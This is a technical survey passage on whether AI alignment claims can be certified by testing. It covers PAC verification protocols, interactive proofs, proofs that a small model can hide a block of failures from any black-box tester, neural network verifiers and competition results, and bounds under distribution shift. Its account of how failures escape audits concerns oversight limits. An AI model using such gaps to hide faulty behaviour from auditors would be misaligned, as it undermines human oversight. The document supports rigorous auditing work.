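An auditor could try to learn a copy of the model from its answers and then inspect the copy, instead of testing properties one at a time. The number of answers needed depends on how flexible the class of candidate functions is. Theorists measure this flexibility by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs 0 or 1, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

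Suppose a class contains every function that outputs "help" for requests to hide a sum of money below some cut-off and "refuse" for all other sums. For any single sum, some functions in the class output "help" and others output "refuse", but none outputs "refuse" for the smaller of two sums and "help" for the larger. The VC dimension, d, of this class is therefore 1. For standard neural networks, d grows at least in proportion to the number of weights.

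*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard sample sizes for learning. Finding a function whose error rate is within ε of the lowest in the class takes on the order of (d + ln(1/α))/ε² labelled examples in the worst case. If some function in the class fits the labels perfectly, as when an auditor copies a network of known architecture, the worst case still takes at least on the order of d/ε examples. If d is taken to be the number of weights, a network with 10 billion weights and an ε of 1 per cent gives a d/ε of a trillion.

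Developers often train small models to imitate large ones with far fewer examples, but this theory does not guarantee that such copies are accurate. An exact copy would also be no easier to inspect than the original. An auditor would want a copy from a simpler class, such as short decision trees, but that class may not contain a close copy of a large model.

For simple classes, a learner can be turned into a tester. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron showed in the 1990s that if a learner always outputs a function from the class ("proper" learning), the class has a property tester that needs only on the order of 1/ε more queries than the learner, where ε is the distance from the class that the tester must detect. Suppose the learner outputs a function h that should disagree with the model on at most 0.1 per cent of inputs. The tester compares h with the model on 628 fresh inputs and accepts if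 they disagree on at most two. If the model belongs to the class and the learner has succeeded, the tester accepts about 97 per cent of the time. If the model disagrees with every function in the class on more than 1 per cent of inputs, it disagrees with h that often too, so the tester accepts at most 5 per cent of the time.

That last guarantee holds wherever h came from, so the auditor can leave the resource-intensive learning to someone else, even someone untrustworthy, and only check the result.

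### A seller's claim and a buyer's check

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes PAC verification as a sale. A seller claims to have collected good data and trained a good model, and a buyer has to decide whether to believe the claim. Suppose the model is a classifier that flags harmful answers, and it disagrees with human labels 15 per cent of the time. The buyer can estimate this error rate from a modest random sample, but it is much harder to tell whether another classifier of the same kind would have done better.

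Goldwasser and colleagues call the checking of such a claim PAC verification. Labelled examples (x, y) come from an unknown distribution, and the loss of a function h is L(h) = Pr( h(x) ≠ y ). Write L(H) for the lowest loss in a class H. The untrusted party, called the prover, claims that

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

The verifier has its own random examples and exchanges messages with the prover. If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with probability at least 1 − α, end up with a function that satisfies the inequality. If the prover is dishonest, the probability that the verifier accepts a function that violates the inequality must be at most α, however much computing power the prover has. A cryptographic proof that the seller ran the promised training program would not guarantee the inequality, because the program may have used poor data or reached a poor result.

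The simplest protocol in the paper applies to classifiers that use a cut-off. Suppose the classifier gives each answer a danger score between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score reaches the cut-off. In this example, the best cut-off is 0.6, and with it the classifier misclassifies 10 per cent of answers. Harmful answers that score below 0.6 make up 7 per cent of all answers, and harmless answers that score 0.6 or above make up the other 3 per cent.

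1. The seller sends the cut-off, its claimed loss of 10 per cent, and two scores, a = 0.50 and b = 0.55. According to the seller, harmful answers scoring below a make up 5 per cent of all answers, and so do harmless answers scoring b or more.
2. The buyer draws fresh labelled answers and measures the loss and both 5 per cent shares.
3. The buyer accepts if all three measurements are close to the seller's figures.

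The scores a and b form a "certificate of loss" because they show that every cut-off misjudges at least 5 per cent of answers. A cut-off of a or higher misses all the harmful answers scoring below a, and a cut-off lower than a flags all the harmless answers scoring b or more.

An honest seller can always find such a pair for half of the lowest loss. In the example, the seller lowers a from 0.6 until the harmful answers below it make up 5 per cent, which leaves 2 per cent as harmful answers between a and 0.6. Harmless answers in that range must also make up at least 2 per cent, because otherwise moving the cut-off down to a would have reduced the errors. So the seller can place b where the harmless answers from b upwards make up 5 per cent.

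This certificate guarantees only that the seller's cut-off has at most about twice the lowest possible loss. A seller offering a cut-off with a 25 per cent loss would need a certificate that every cut-off has a loss of at least 12.5 per cent, which cannot exist if the best cut-off has a loss of 10 per cent.

### Where checking is cheaper

With a single cut-off, the buyer gains nothing by verifying the claim. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the three shares to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 24,000 labelled answers, and the buyer could find a good cut-off with a similar number.

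Verification takes fewer examples than learning when the classifier has a separate cut-off for each of d topics. This class has VC dimension d, so learning it takes on the order of d examples for a fixed accuracy. To verify, the seller sends d pairs of scores, and the buyer checks whether the errors are spread over the topics as the seller says. This check takes on the order of √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 topics, that is on the order of 100 examples instead of 10,000, though the constants may be large.

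The square root comes from counting repeats. If 10,000 groups are equally likely, about 118 random draws are enough to make a repeat more likely than not, and a distribution far from the claimed one produces more repeats. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the buyer could not use so few examples without the seller. Even estimating the lowest loss would take nearly d examples, as would learning a function with at most about twice that loss.

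A prover can also make up for a verifier's limited access to a function. Goldwasser and colleagues consider functions that are weighted sums of a few parities. The prover can query the function on any input, while the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier asks the prover for the answers it needs, but arranges the questions so that it already knows a random subset of the answers from its own examples. The prover does not know which ones, so it risks being caught if it lies often. An auditor with only recorded conversations could in principle use this method to benefit from the developer's ability to choose prompts.

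The theorem assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Its bound on the number of queries the prover makes grows as ℓ³t⁵/ε⁵, where ℓ is the number of input bits and t is the number of parities. With 20 bits, five parities and ε = 0.1, this factor is 2.5 trillion, although there are only about a million possible inputs.

For some classes, checking takes almost as many examples as learning. In one construction, the correct label is always 1, but every function in the class labels exactly half of the inputs 0. The best function therefore makes its mistakes on the rarest inputs. The verifier must find out for itself which inputs are rare, and this takes on the order of d examples.

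Mutreja and Shafer (2022) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that verifying any class of VC dimension d takes at least on the order of √d random examples. If d is 10 billion, this is about 100,000 examples, which a large auditor could collect. But their protocol matching this bound is for unions of intervals on a line, which are far simpler than neural networks. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for other classes of Boolean functions, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) relates PAC verification more generally to testing whether a distribution matches a claimed one.

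### Letting the developer do most of the judging

An auditor usually cares more about how often a model fails than about whether it is the best in its class. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies the same division of labour to claims about failure rates. If g is the gap between the error in a claim that the auditor must tolerate and the error it must catch, the developer judges on the order of 1/g² answers and the auditor only on the order of 1/g.

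Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 10 per cent of harmless requests. The developer fixes the model, a public program that generates requests, and the rules for judging answers. A later lottery draw determines which 18,445 requests the program generates, so the developer cannot choose easy ones. The developer labels all the answers and publishes the labels, and the auditor rejudges 299 of the answers at random. If more than 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. If the auditor finds none, the published rate should be within two percentage points of the true one. The procedure has a 5 per cent chance of drawing an unlucky sample of requests and a 5 per cent chance of missing false labels.

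Other auditors can check the same published labels with just as little work. Couteau and colleagues also give a version with much shorter messages, in which the developer first sends only the total number of refusals. The developer then splits the answers in half and states a count for each half, and the auditor picks one half at random. They repeat this until one answer is left, which the auditor judges. Whenever a count is false, the count for at least one of its halves must also be false.

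The developer's help saves few tests when the claimed rate is close to zero. An auditor working alone can certify a failure rate of at most 1 per cent after 299 tests without a failure. No protocol can certify a rate of at most p0 with far fewer than 1/p0 tests, because a dishonest developer could label every answer as acceptable, and the auditor would notice only by finding a failure. The method is more useful for rates in the middle of the range, such as the rate of needless refusals or average helpfulness.

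The auditor also saves less work when the requests come from real users. Couteau and colleagues prove that it must then collect on the order of 1/g² fresh requests, although it needs to judge only on the order of 1/g answers. If the requests are generated instead, the certificate covers only the generator's distribution.

Disagreement between judges sets a stricter limit. If the developer's and the auditor's judges may disagree on 2 per cent of answers, the gap g must be more than 4 percentage points, because the auditor's labels are consistent with rates from the developer's judge that are up to 4 points apart, which no amount of further testing can distinguish.

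### Models that prove their answers

A bound on average loss does not establish whether a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give an answer and then prove it to a simple checking program. The program must reject every wrong answer with high probability, for every input and every possible prover, including a model trained to get wrong answers accepted. The model's "verifiability" is the probability that it gives an answer and proves it, for an input drawn from a stated distribution.

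In one experiment, a transformer with 6.3 million parameters computed the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000 and gave a pair of multipliers as proof. For 30 and 42, the model should answer 6 and give the multipliers 3 and −2. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so none can be larger than 6. The same argument works for any pair of numbers, so the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

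| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Amit and colleagues measured verifiability on 1,000 pairs of numbers held out of the training data. The model trained on answers with proofs failed to prove almost two-fifths of its correct answers, so a missing proof was weak evidence of a mistake. Adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training data raised verifiability the most. The models also proved more answers than they could have using only as many steps as the training data showed.

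Each task needed its own trained model and its own checker. Amit and colleagues regard the now common practice of training language models with "verifiable rewards" as an implementation of their reward method. But users of those models get a guarantee only if a sound checker also examines the answer they receive. A few unit tests, for example, are not a sound checker, because a program that passes them may still be wrong on other inputs.

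### Which alignment claims fit

| Claim | Specification | Possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The model needlessly refuses about 10% of requests from a public generator | A fixed judging rule | The average rate on that distribution |
| A harm classifier is nearly the best of its kind | Human labels | Average loss close to the lowest in the class |
| This program never writes outside its folder | A formal rule about the program | A proof for that program |
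| This advice is honest and in the user's interest | None agreed | At most a rate according to a named judge |
| The model has no tendency to sabotage safety research | None agreed | None from these methods |

Couteau and colleagues show that many other claims reduce to a few average rates. Comparing refusal rates between two groups of users takes two rates per group, the share of all requests that come from the group and the share of all requests that both come from the group and are refused. These estimates must be very accurate when a group is small. If a group sends 1 per cent of requests, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the second share changes the group's estimated refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

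For advice and honesty, the guarantee can only be about a judge's labels. If the people who label the answers approve of flattering but misleading advice, a classifier with nearly the lowest loss will label it acceptable too.

When a formal rule defines correctness, as it does for some of the code that AI agents write, proofs about single answers are the strongest option because the user does not have to trust the model. However, such a proof covers only the properties in the rule. For example, a program proven never to write outside its folder might still send the folder's contents to a stranger.

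Some researchers are trying to extend interactive proofs to questions that need human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs proofs for computations that consult an oracle, an outside source of answers, and Couteau and colleagues report that these proofs tolerate a small share of wrong answers. If the oracle is a person, such a proof could show that a conclusion follows from that person's judgements by an agreed procedure, but it could not rule out a mistake that most of those judgements share.

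*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives conditions under which a discussion with a language model counts as an interactive proof. Its result treats the verifier as an algorithm, so applying it to a person would require a separate formal model of how that person decides.

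## Claims about every input

"No prompt will get this model to write working instructions for a nerve agent" is a claim about every input, so a bound on the average failure rate does not support it. No feasible number of tests can support it either, unless the auditor knows something about the model beyond its answers.

### The two-system argument

Suppose an auditor tests model A on a finite number of prompts. Model A never fails on any prompt, so it passes every test. Model B gives the same answers to those prompts but a harmful answer to some other prompt. If the auditor had tested B instead, the prompts, answers and verdict would have been the same. The auditor therefore either wrongly certifies B or wrongly refuses to certify A. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers does not help, because the same answers lead the auditor to the same next prompt.

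This conclusion rests on four premises:

- The auditor leaves some prompts untried.
- The verdict depends only on the prompts and the answers.
- A single failing prompt makes the claim false.
- Model B is one of the models that the auditor has to consider possible.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 ten-token prompts, so an auditor of a language model will always leave some untried. Anyone who tests without internal access and wants to certify "never" also has to accept the next two premises. The argument therefore depends on whether B is possible. Wu and colleagues point out that such a B always exists if the model could be any function. It need not exist if the auditor knows more. For example, an auditor who knew that the model computed a parity could rule out nearly every rival with a few random tests.

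An auditor who picks prompts at random might pick one on which B fails, but the chance is tiny if B fails on few prompts. If B's outputs are random, the auditor can also miss a failure on a prompt they tried, because the failure's elicitation probability could be one in a trillion.

### Hiding an interval of failures

Model B may sound contrived, like a good model with a list of exceptions attached. Wu and colleagues prove that, for Boolean circuits, limiting size does not exclude such models, even though a small model cannot store a long list. Boolean circuits pass n input bits through gates such as AND, OR and NOT and output a single bit.

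Let an output of 1 mean a failure. The tester may query any inputs, adaptively and at random, and has to estimate how many of the 2^n inputs fail, to within M. According to the theorem, no tester with T queries can do this with probability 2/3 for every circuit if

T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2^n / 4.

The only condition on size is that the class includes circuits with a certain number of gates per input bit. The proof hides a block of failures where the tester is unlikely to look:

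1. Flip a coin. On heads, the circuit never fails. On tails, read each input as a whole number, pick a random interval of 2M + 1 consecutive numbers, and let the circuit fail on exactly those.
2. As long as every answer is a pass, the tester sends the same queries in both cases. The position of the interval therefore has no influence on where the tester looks.
3. Each query has a chance of about (2M + 1)/2^n of landing in the interval, so all T queries miss it with probability at least 3/4.
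4. A tester that sees only passes has to name one number, and no number is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1. If the tester names M or less, it is wrong whenever the coin landed tails and the queries missed, which has probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If it names more than M, it is wrong whenever the coin landed heads.

The tester is therefore wrong at least 3/8 of the time, more than the 1/3 that the theorem allows. A randomized tester is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it does no better on average. The failing circuit is small because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers, inclusive.

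There are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible 100-bit inputs. To count the failures among them to within a million, a tester needs more than 1.6 × 10^23 queries, which would take five million years at a billion queries a second. Yet a circuit that fails on two million consecutive inputs needs only about 300 gates and can be described in about 6,000 bits.

The tester can therefore fail even after getting far more answers than the model's description has bits. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining circuits, about 6,000 answers would identify the right one. But a pass rules out only the intervals that contain the tested input, which are fewer than two in every 10^24 intervals.

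Random tests can still bound the failure rate, but such a bound barely limits the number of failures. An upper bound of 0.1 per cent is compatible with no failures, two million or 10²⁷.

### One extra attention head

Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove such a result for a simplified form of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They ask how many labelled examples it takes to single out one function from a class of candidates if someone picks the most informative examples.

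Their sharpest result is for circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. If such a circuit computes a function with s gates, and the candidates include all circuits of the same depth with s + 1 gates, the tester has to try all 2^n inputs to rule out every other function. This is because the extra gate can detect one particular input. It gives a weight of +1 to each bit that is 1 in that input and −1 to each bit that is 0, and its threshold is the number of ones. A large enough weight from this gate to the output gate then changes the circuit's output on that input alone. Such a circuit exists for every input, and each example rules out only one of them.

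If the tester knows that the circuit has at most s gates, some functions need only a number of examples that grows polynomially with n. Allowing for one more gate means that those same functions need every possible input. For transformers, the same jump occurs when the tester allows for one extra attention head (a component that lets one position in the text read from others) in the last layer and six extra numbers per position. If the tester accepts a fixed error rate instead of exact correctness, a polynomial number of well-chosen examples is again enough.

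An auditor could therefore answer the two-system argument by restricting the class of models, but the restriction would have to be extremely precise, and nobody knows the smallest network that could behave like a given language model. It is more promising to restrict the class to models that training produces, since training may rarely produce a model like B. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether this is so, but one of their experiments is relevant.

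They trained small transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. At each of three lengths, 150 models made no mistakes on two checks, each covering up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. They then tested these models on a much larger set of new pairs.

| Length of the numbers | Models with errors in the larger test | Median number of errors among those models |
|---|---|---|
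| 8 bits | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models made a mistake on the same sum. Ten well-chosen sums would expose them all, but a tester choosing sums at random would need 3,010,601 of the roughly 3.1 million in the test to have a 95 per cent chance of exposing them all. Ordinary training can therefore produce models like B without anyone planting a fault. Passing the checks was still good evidence that a model was correct, since 140 of the 150 models made no mistakes in the larger test. It was weaker evidence at 12 bits, where almost a third of the models that had passed were faulty.

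### A trilemma for alignment

Agarwal combines the two-system argument with results about computation to conclude that no procedure for certifying alignment over all inputs can be sound, complete and tractable, where "tractable" means running in time at most polynomial in the size of the model. Any two of these are possible together. An exact solver is sound and complete if it is allowed exponential time, and a fast method can be sound if it is allowed to withhold certificates from good models. A procedure that certifies every model is fast and complete.

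The part about testing is weaker than it looks because it assumes something close to its conclusion. It assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that agree on all of them but have different alignment scores, which is the premise that model B is possible. The only remaining step is that identical answers lead to identical verdicts. Strictly speaking, the assumption is also slightly too weak for the proof, because two systems with different scores may both be above the pass mark.

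Agarwal defends the assumption by arguing that if finite tests could certify alignment, "aligned" would only mean "passes the tests". But whether tests can establish more than that depends on which models are possible, as Agarwal's example shows. The model in the example takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1, the desired answer, if the number is above the model's threshold θ. The model counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, which means it gives the desired answer on at least 95 per cent of inputs.

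Agarwal observes that no tester can distinguish a threshold θ of 0.04 from one of 0.06 without a query between the two. However, a tester who knows that the definition of alignment sets the limit at 0.05 would query there, and that one query settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. A tester who did not know the limit could query 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the interval. Ten queries locate θ to within one part in 1,024.

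Agarwal also proves that any sound procedure with n queries must wrongly reject the aligned models in some interval of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, or about 0.045 for ten queries. The proof fixes the queries first and then places the limit for alignment in the widest gap between them. But a real auditor knows the limit before testing and can choose the queries accordingly.

Agarwal's definition of soundness allows no chance of error, which excludes every certificate based on random sampling. In the example, alignment requires only a failure rate of at most 5 per cent. If the auditor accepts a 5 per cent chance of error, 59 random tests without a failure certify that claim for any model, whether or not it has a threshold. These tests cannot certify that the model never fails, but the example does not require that.

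The trilemma also mixes query access with access to the weights. Agarwal's verifier receives the model itself, so it could read the weights and tell apart two models that answer every query identically. In the example, it would read θ. The two-system argument does not apply to such a verifier, which is limited instead by the time needed to work out what the weights imply.

### Hardness and undecidability

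Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying a network of ReLU units is NP-complete. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The basic idea is that such networks can encode logic puzzles such as the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", all of which must be true. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a set of test problems made by turning such formulas into networks.

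In a simple version of the encoding, each clause gets a ReLU unit that computes

max(0, 1 − number of true terms in the clause).

The unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable detect inputs other than 0 and 1. The network can then produce a certain combination of outputs only if the formula can be true. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every satisfiability problem. Agarwal assumes that P ≠ NP, in which case no such method exists. This result concerns the hardest networks, and a particular network may be easy to verify.

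For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, take any program Q and a model that refuses harmful requests unless Q would finish within as many steps as the prompt has characters. The model fails on some prompt exactly if Q eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for every Q.

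The construction needs prompts of unlimited length. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not cover deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, and that only the NP-hardness result applies to them. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) work out how such limits affect the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given transformer output 1, which could represent a failure.

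| Restriction | Difficulty of finding out whether any input fails |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Maximum input length | Decidable; NP-complete if one measures running time against that length, harder if against the number of digits in it |
| Fixed number of bits per value | Decidable, but can take at least exponential time |

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows why fixed precision alone helps so little. In a simplified model of transformers, a network whose size is polynomial in N can count up to 2^(2^N). The shortest input on which it fails can therefore be extremely long. Deciding whether such an input exists takes memory that grows exponentially with the network's size.

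A context window limits the length of a prompt, so in principle someone could check every prompt that fits. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) recovers a form of undecidability for finite machines by requiring a single proof that covers all finite hardware configurations. A developer certifying one deployed model does not need such a proof, so the obstacle in practice is running time.

### What network verifiers can prove

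With internal access, a program can sometimes prove a claim about infinitely many inputs without trying them. The usual method calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of the units that feed into it. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, the network computes

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5),

and the claim is that f(x) is never negative. The first unit's output is between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so this method shows only that f(x) is at least −0.5. The result is too pessimistic because it ignores the fact that both units receive the same x. The program therefore splits the problem. For x up to 0.5, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at least 0. For x above 0.5, the first outputs at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5. The difference is never negative in either half, which proves the claim. In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with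 every unit, which is where the exponential running time comes from.

Agarwal tried the method without splitting on a network with two inputs and one layer of 32 ReLU units. The network should output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. The method certified up to 49 per cent of the square, and Agarwal presents the shortfall as confirmation of the trilemma. A better method would determine whether the network meets the requirement across the whole square. Each unit switches on or off at a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The network is linear within each region, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and a program can check all the corners almost instantly.

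Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verification tools on much harder problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 3,618 problems, each with a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. These are some of the tasks:

| What the tool has to prove | Number of parameters |
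|---|---|
| A controller keeps a simple system safe from every certified state in a bounded region | 1,000–4,000 |
| An aircraft collision-avoidance network behaves as required for given ranges of inputs | 13,000 |
| A small vision transformer gives the same label after slight changes to an image | 68,000–76,000 |
| A large image classifier gives the same label after changes to some or all pixels | 138 million |

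The controllers come closest to a proof of "never". The tool has to show that every state the network certifies as safe obeys the safety rule and leads only to certified states. These systems have only two to six input dimensions. Most image tasks concern only inputs close to one given picture.

In the main track of the 2025 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. It won again in 2026. Another 2025 entrant, SobolBox, relies on sampling rather than proof. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developers describe these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers accepted 1,122 of these verdicts under the strictest rule for counterexamples. When they also counted violations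 within one part in a million, to allow for rounding, 382 of the 1,122 were wrong.

Rounding affects proofs as well. Many tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round them. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a rule on one machine but not on another. Verifiers can also contain bugs, and two of the other tools in 2025 gave a few wrong answers. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

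Language models are far too large for these tools. A model with 10 billion weights is about 70 times as large as the biggest network in the competition, and more than 100,000 times as large as the vision transformers in the table. A much faster tool would still need a formal definition of "harmful".

One set of problems in the competition does concern text. Its networks have about 4,000 parameters each and recognise either medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Another model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The tool has to prove that the small network gives the right label to every point in a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence. Such a network could screen prompts for a larger system. But the proof does not cover the model that produces the numbers, so a new rewording may land outside the box, where the small network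 could mislabel it.

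## When test inputs differ from the inputs met in use

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 299 random requests in English, sees no failures and certifies a failure rate of at most 1 per cent. If a tenth of real requests are in Welsh and the model fails on all of those, its failure rate in use is at least 10 per cent. The certificate is still correct, because it covers only the distribution the auditor sampled. More English tests would tighten the bound without revealing the problem. The auditor can't conclude anything about use without knowing something about how requests in use differ from the test requests.

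### Carrying a bound from testing to use

An input x has probability P(x) in testing and Q(x) in use, and the model fails on it with probability h(x). The failure rate is the sum over all inputs of P(x)·h(x) in testing and of Q(x)·h(x) in use. The input x has to include everything the model receives, such as the system prompt, because otherwise h(x) could differ between testing and use.

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The two failure rates differ by the sum of (Q(x) − P(x))·h(x). This sum is largest if the model always fails on the inputs that are more common in use and never fails on the others, and it then equals TV. Therefore

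failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + TV.

Another bound applies if no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing. In that case Q(x)·h(x) is at most c·P(x)·h(x) for every input, and adding these up gives

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in testing.

| Difference between testing and use | Bound in use after certifying 1% in testing | Clean tests needed to certify 1% in use |
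|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 299 |
| TV of 0.5% | 1.5% | 598 |
| TV of 5% | 6% | No number is enough |
| No input more than 5 times as likely | 5% | 1,497 |

If the auditor knows only that the total variation distance between test inputs and inputs in use is 5 per cent, the model might fail on the inputs that testing under-represents, and more tests do not help. It is more useful to know that no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, because the auditor can then make up for the difference by running about c times as many tests.

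The ratio bound can be strong even when the distributions are very different. Suppose half of the test distribution consists of prompts that never occur in use, and each of the other prompts is twice as likely in use as in testing. TV is then 50 per cent and c is 2. An auditor who certifies 1 per cent in testing then gets a bound of 51 per cent from the distance and 2 per cent from the ratio.

However, a single input that occurs in use but never in testing makes c infinite. The auditor can set such inputs aside and assume that the model fails on all of them. If they make up 0.5 per cent of use, c is 5 for everything else, and the tests have certified a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent, then the failure rate in use is at most 5 × 0.1 + 0.5, or 1 per cent.

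If the auditor knows how test inputs differ from those met in use, testing that difference separately often takes fewer tests. In Srivastava's example of the self-driving car, suppose it snows on 0.1 per cent of test drives and half of the owner's drives. Snow is then 500 times as common for the owner, so certifying a failure rate of at most 1 per cent on the owner's drives takes about 150,000 failure-free drives from the original test distribution. If snow is the only difference, 299 failure-free drives in snow and 299 without snow are enough. A car that fails on more than 1 per cent of the owner's drives must have a failure rate above 1 per cent in at least one of the two conditions, and it has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 drives in that condition.

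Nobody can measure c or TV directly for text. Almost every long prompt is unique, so two samples would share few prompts even if they came from the same distribution. An auditor can show that two distributions are far apart by finding a classifier that distinguishes their samples, but failing to find one does not show that the distributions are close.

### Certifying several environments at once

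A model with a low overall failure rate can still fail often for a particular group of users. An auditor may therefore want to estimate the failure rate to within ε in each of m environments, such as the m companies that use a model. Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case this takes on the order of m/ε² tests. In their proof, each environment contains a single input, and the model's failure rate on it is randomly set slightly above or slightly below one half. The auditor learns nothing about one environment by testing another, and so needs about 1/ε² tests in each. Estimating only the highest of the m failure rates takes about as many tests, because any environment could be the worst.

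With 100 companies, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,659 tests per company, or 165,900 in total, to ensure at most a 5 per cent chance that at least one estimate is off by more than five percentage points.

If the environments overlap, the auditor can use the same tests for all of them. Let pᵢ be the distribution of inputs in environment i, and let q be a pooled distribution that covers every environment. The method has three steps:

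1. Draw inputs from q and record a 1 for each failure and a 0 for each pass.
2. For environment i, multiply each result by the weight pᵢ(x)/q(x). An input that is half as common in the pool as in the environment counts twice, so the weighted results have the right average.
3. Divide the weighted results into blocks, average each block, and take the median of these averages. A few very large weights can distort the average of one block, but they have little effect on the median.

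The number of tests depends on how much the weights vary. The chi-squared divergence measures this as the average over the pool of (pᵢ(x)/q(x) − 1)², which is zero if the pool matches the environment exactly. Each possible pool has a largest divergence over the m environments. The chi-squared radius, V, is the smallest value of this maximum over all possible pools.

The variance of a weighted result is at most 1 + V for the best pool. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of 8(1 + V)/ε² tests has at most a 1/8 chance of being off by more than ε. The median can be that far off only if at least half of the blocks are, and this becomes exponentially less likely as the number of blocks grows. On the order of log(m/α) blocks are enough for all m estimates to be accurate with probability 1 − α, so the total number of tests is on the order of

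(1 + V)·log(m/α)/ε².

Suppose 90 per cent of each company's requests come from a common stream of office questions and the other 10 per cent are specific to that company. The best pool for 100 such companies takes about 47.4 per cent of its requests from the common stream and 0.526 per cent from each company's own requests. When the auditor estimates one company's failure rate, results on common requests get a weight of 1.9, results on that company's own requests get 19, and results on other companies' requests get zero. The average squared weight is 0.474 × 1.9² + 0.00526 × 19², or about 3.61, which makes V 2.61. Pooling therefore reduces the factor of 100 for separate testing to about 3.61.

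The actual saving depends on the constants. With the block sizes in the proof, the median method would need about 150,000 tests, only slightly fewer than separate testing would. But no weight in this example exceeds 19, so the auditor can use a plain average and Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance. With this method, about 26,000 tests are enough.

Pooling can also help an auditor who does not know the use distribution but can narrow it down to a family. Suppose requests have 20 yes-or-no features, each occurring independently with the same unknown probability θ. The auditor can build a pool by sampling each combination of features in proportion to the highest probability that any θ gives it. The average squared weight is then at most about 6.3 for every θ from 0 to 1. This bound grows only with the square root of the number of features. Apart from a logarithmic factor,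 the auditor can cover every θ with about six times as many tests as one known θ would need. The guarantee does not cover features that occur together more often than they would by chance.

Wu and colleagues also prove that any tester who samples from a fixed pool needs at least on the order of V/ε² tests. Their proof requires that no input be more than cS/ε times as likely in any environment as in the pool, where c is a small constant and S is the largest average squared weight for any environment. With c = 1/8, the value in their proof, the 100 companies meet this condition when ε is at most about 2.4 percentage points.

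The condition excludes cases in which V overstates the difficulty. Suppose an environment differs from the pool only in how often some rare inputs occur, and that together they have a probability of one in a thousand in the environment and one in a billion in the pool. The chi-squared divergence is then about 1,000, but these inputs can change the failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. An auditor who needs an accuracy of one percentage point can ignore them. It is an open question whether a similar lower bound holds without the condition. Some families with a V of at most 1 still need on the order of log(m)/ε² tests, so the logarithm in the upper bound is unavoidable in general.

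All these results assume that the auditor knows the distribution of inputs in every environment. A developer can measure how often users write in Welsh or ask about tax, and reweight for that, but it cannot calculate the probability that someone will type a particular prompt.

### Replaying past conversations

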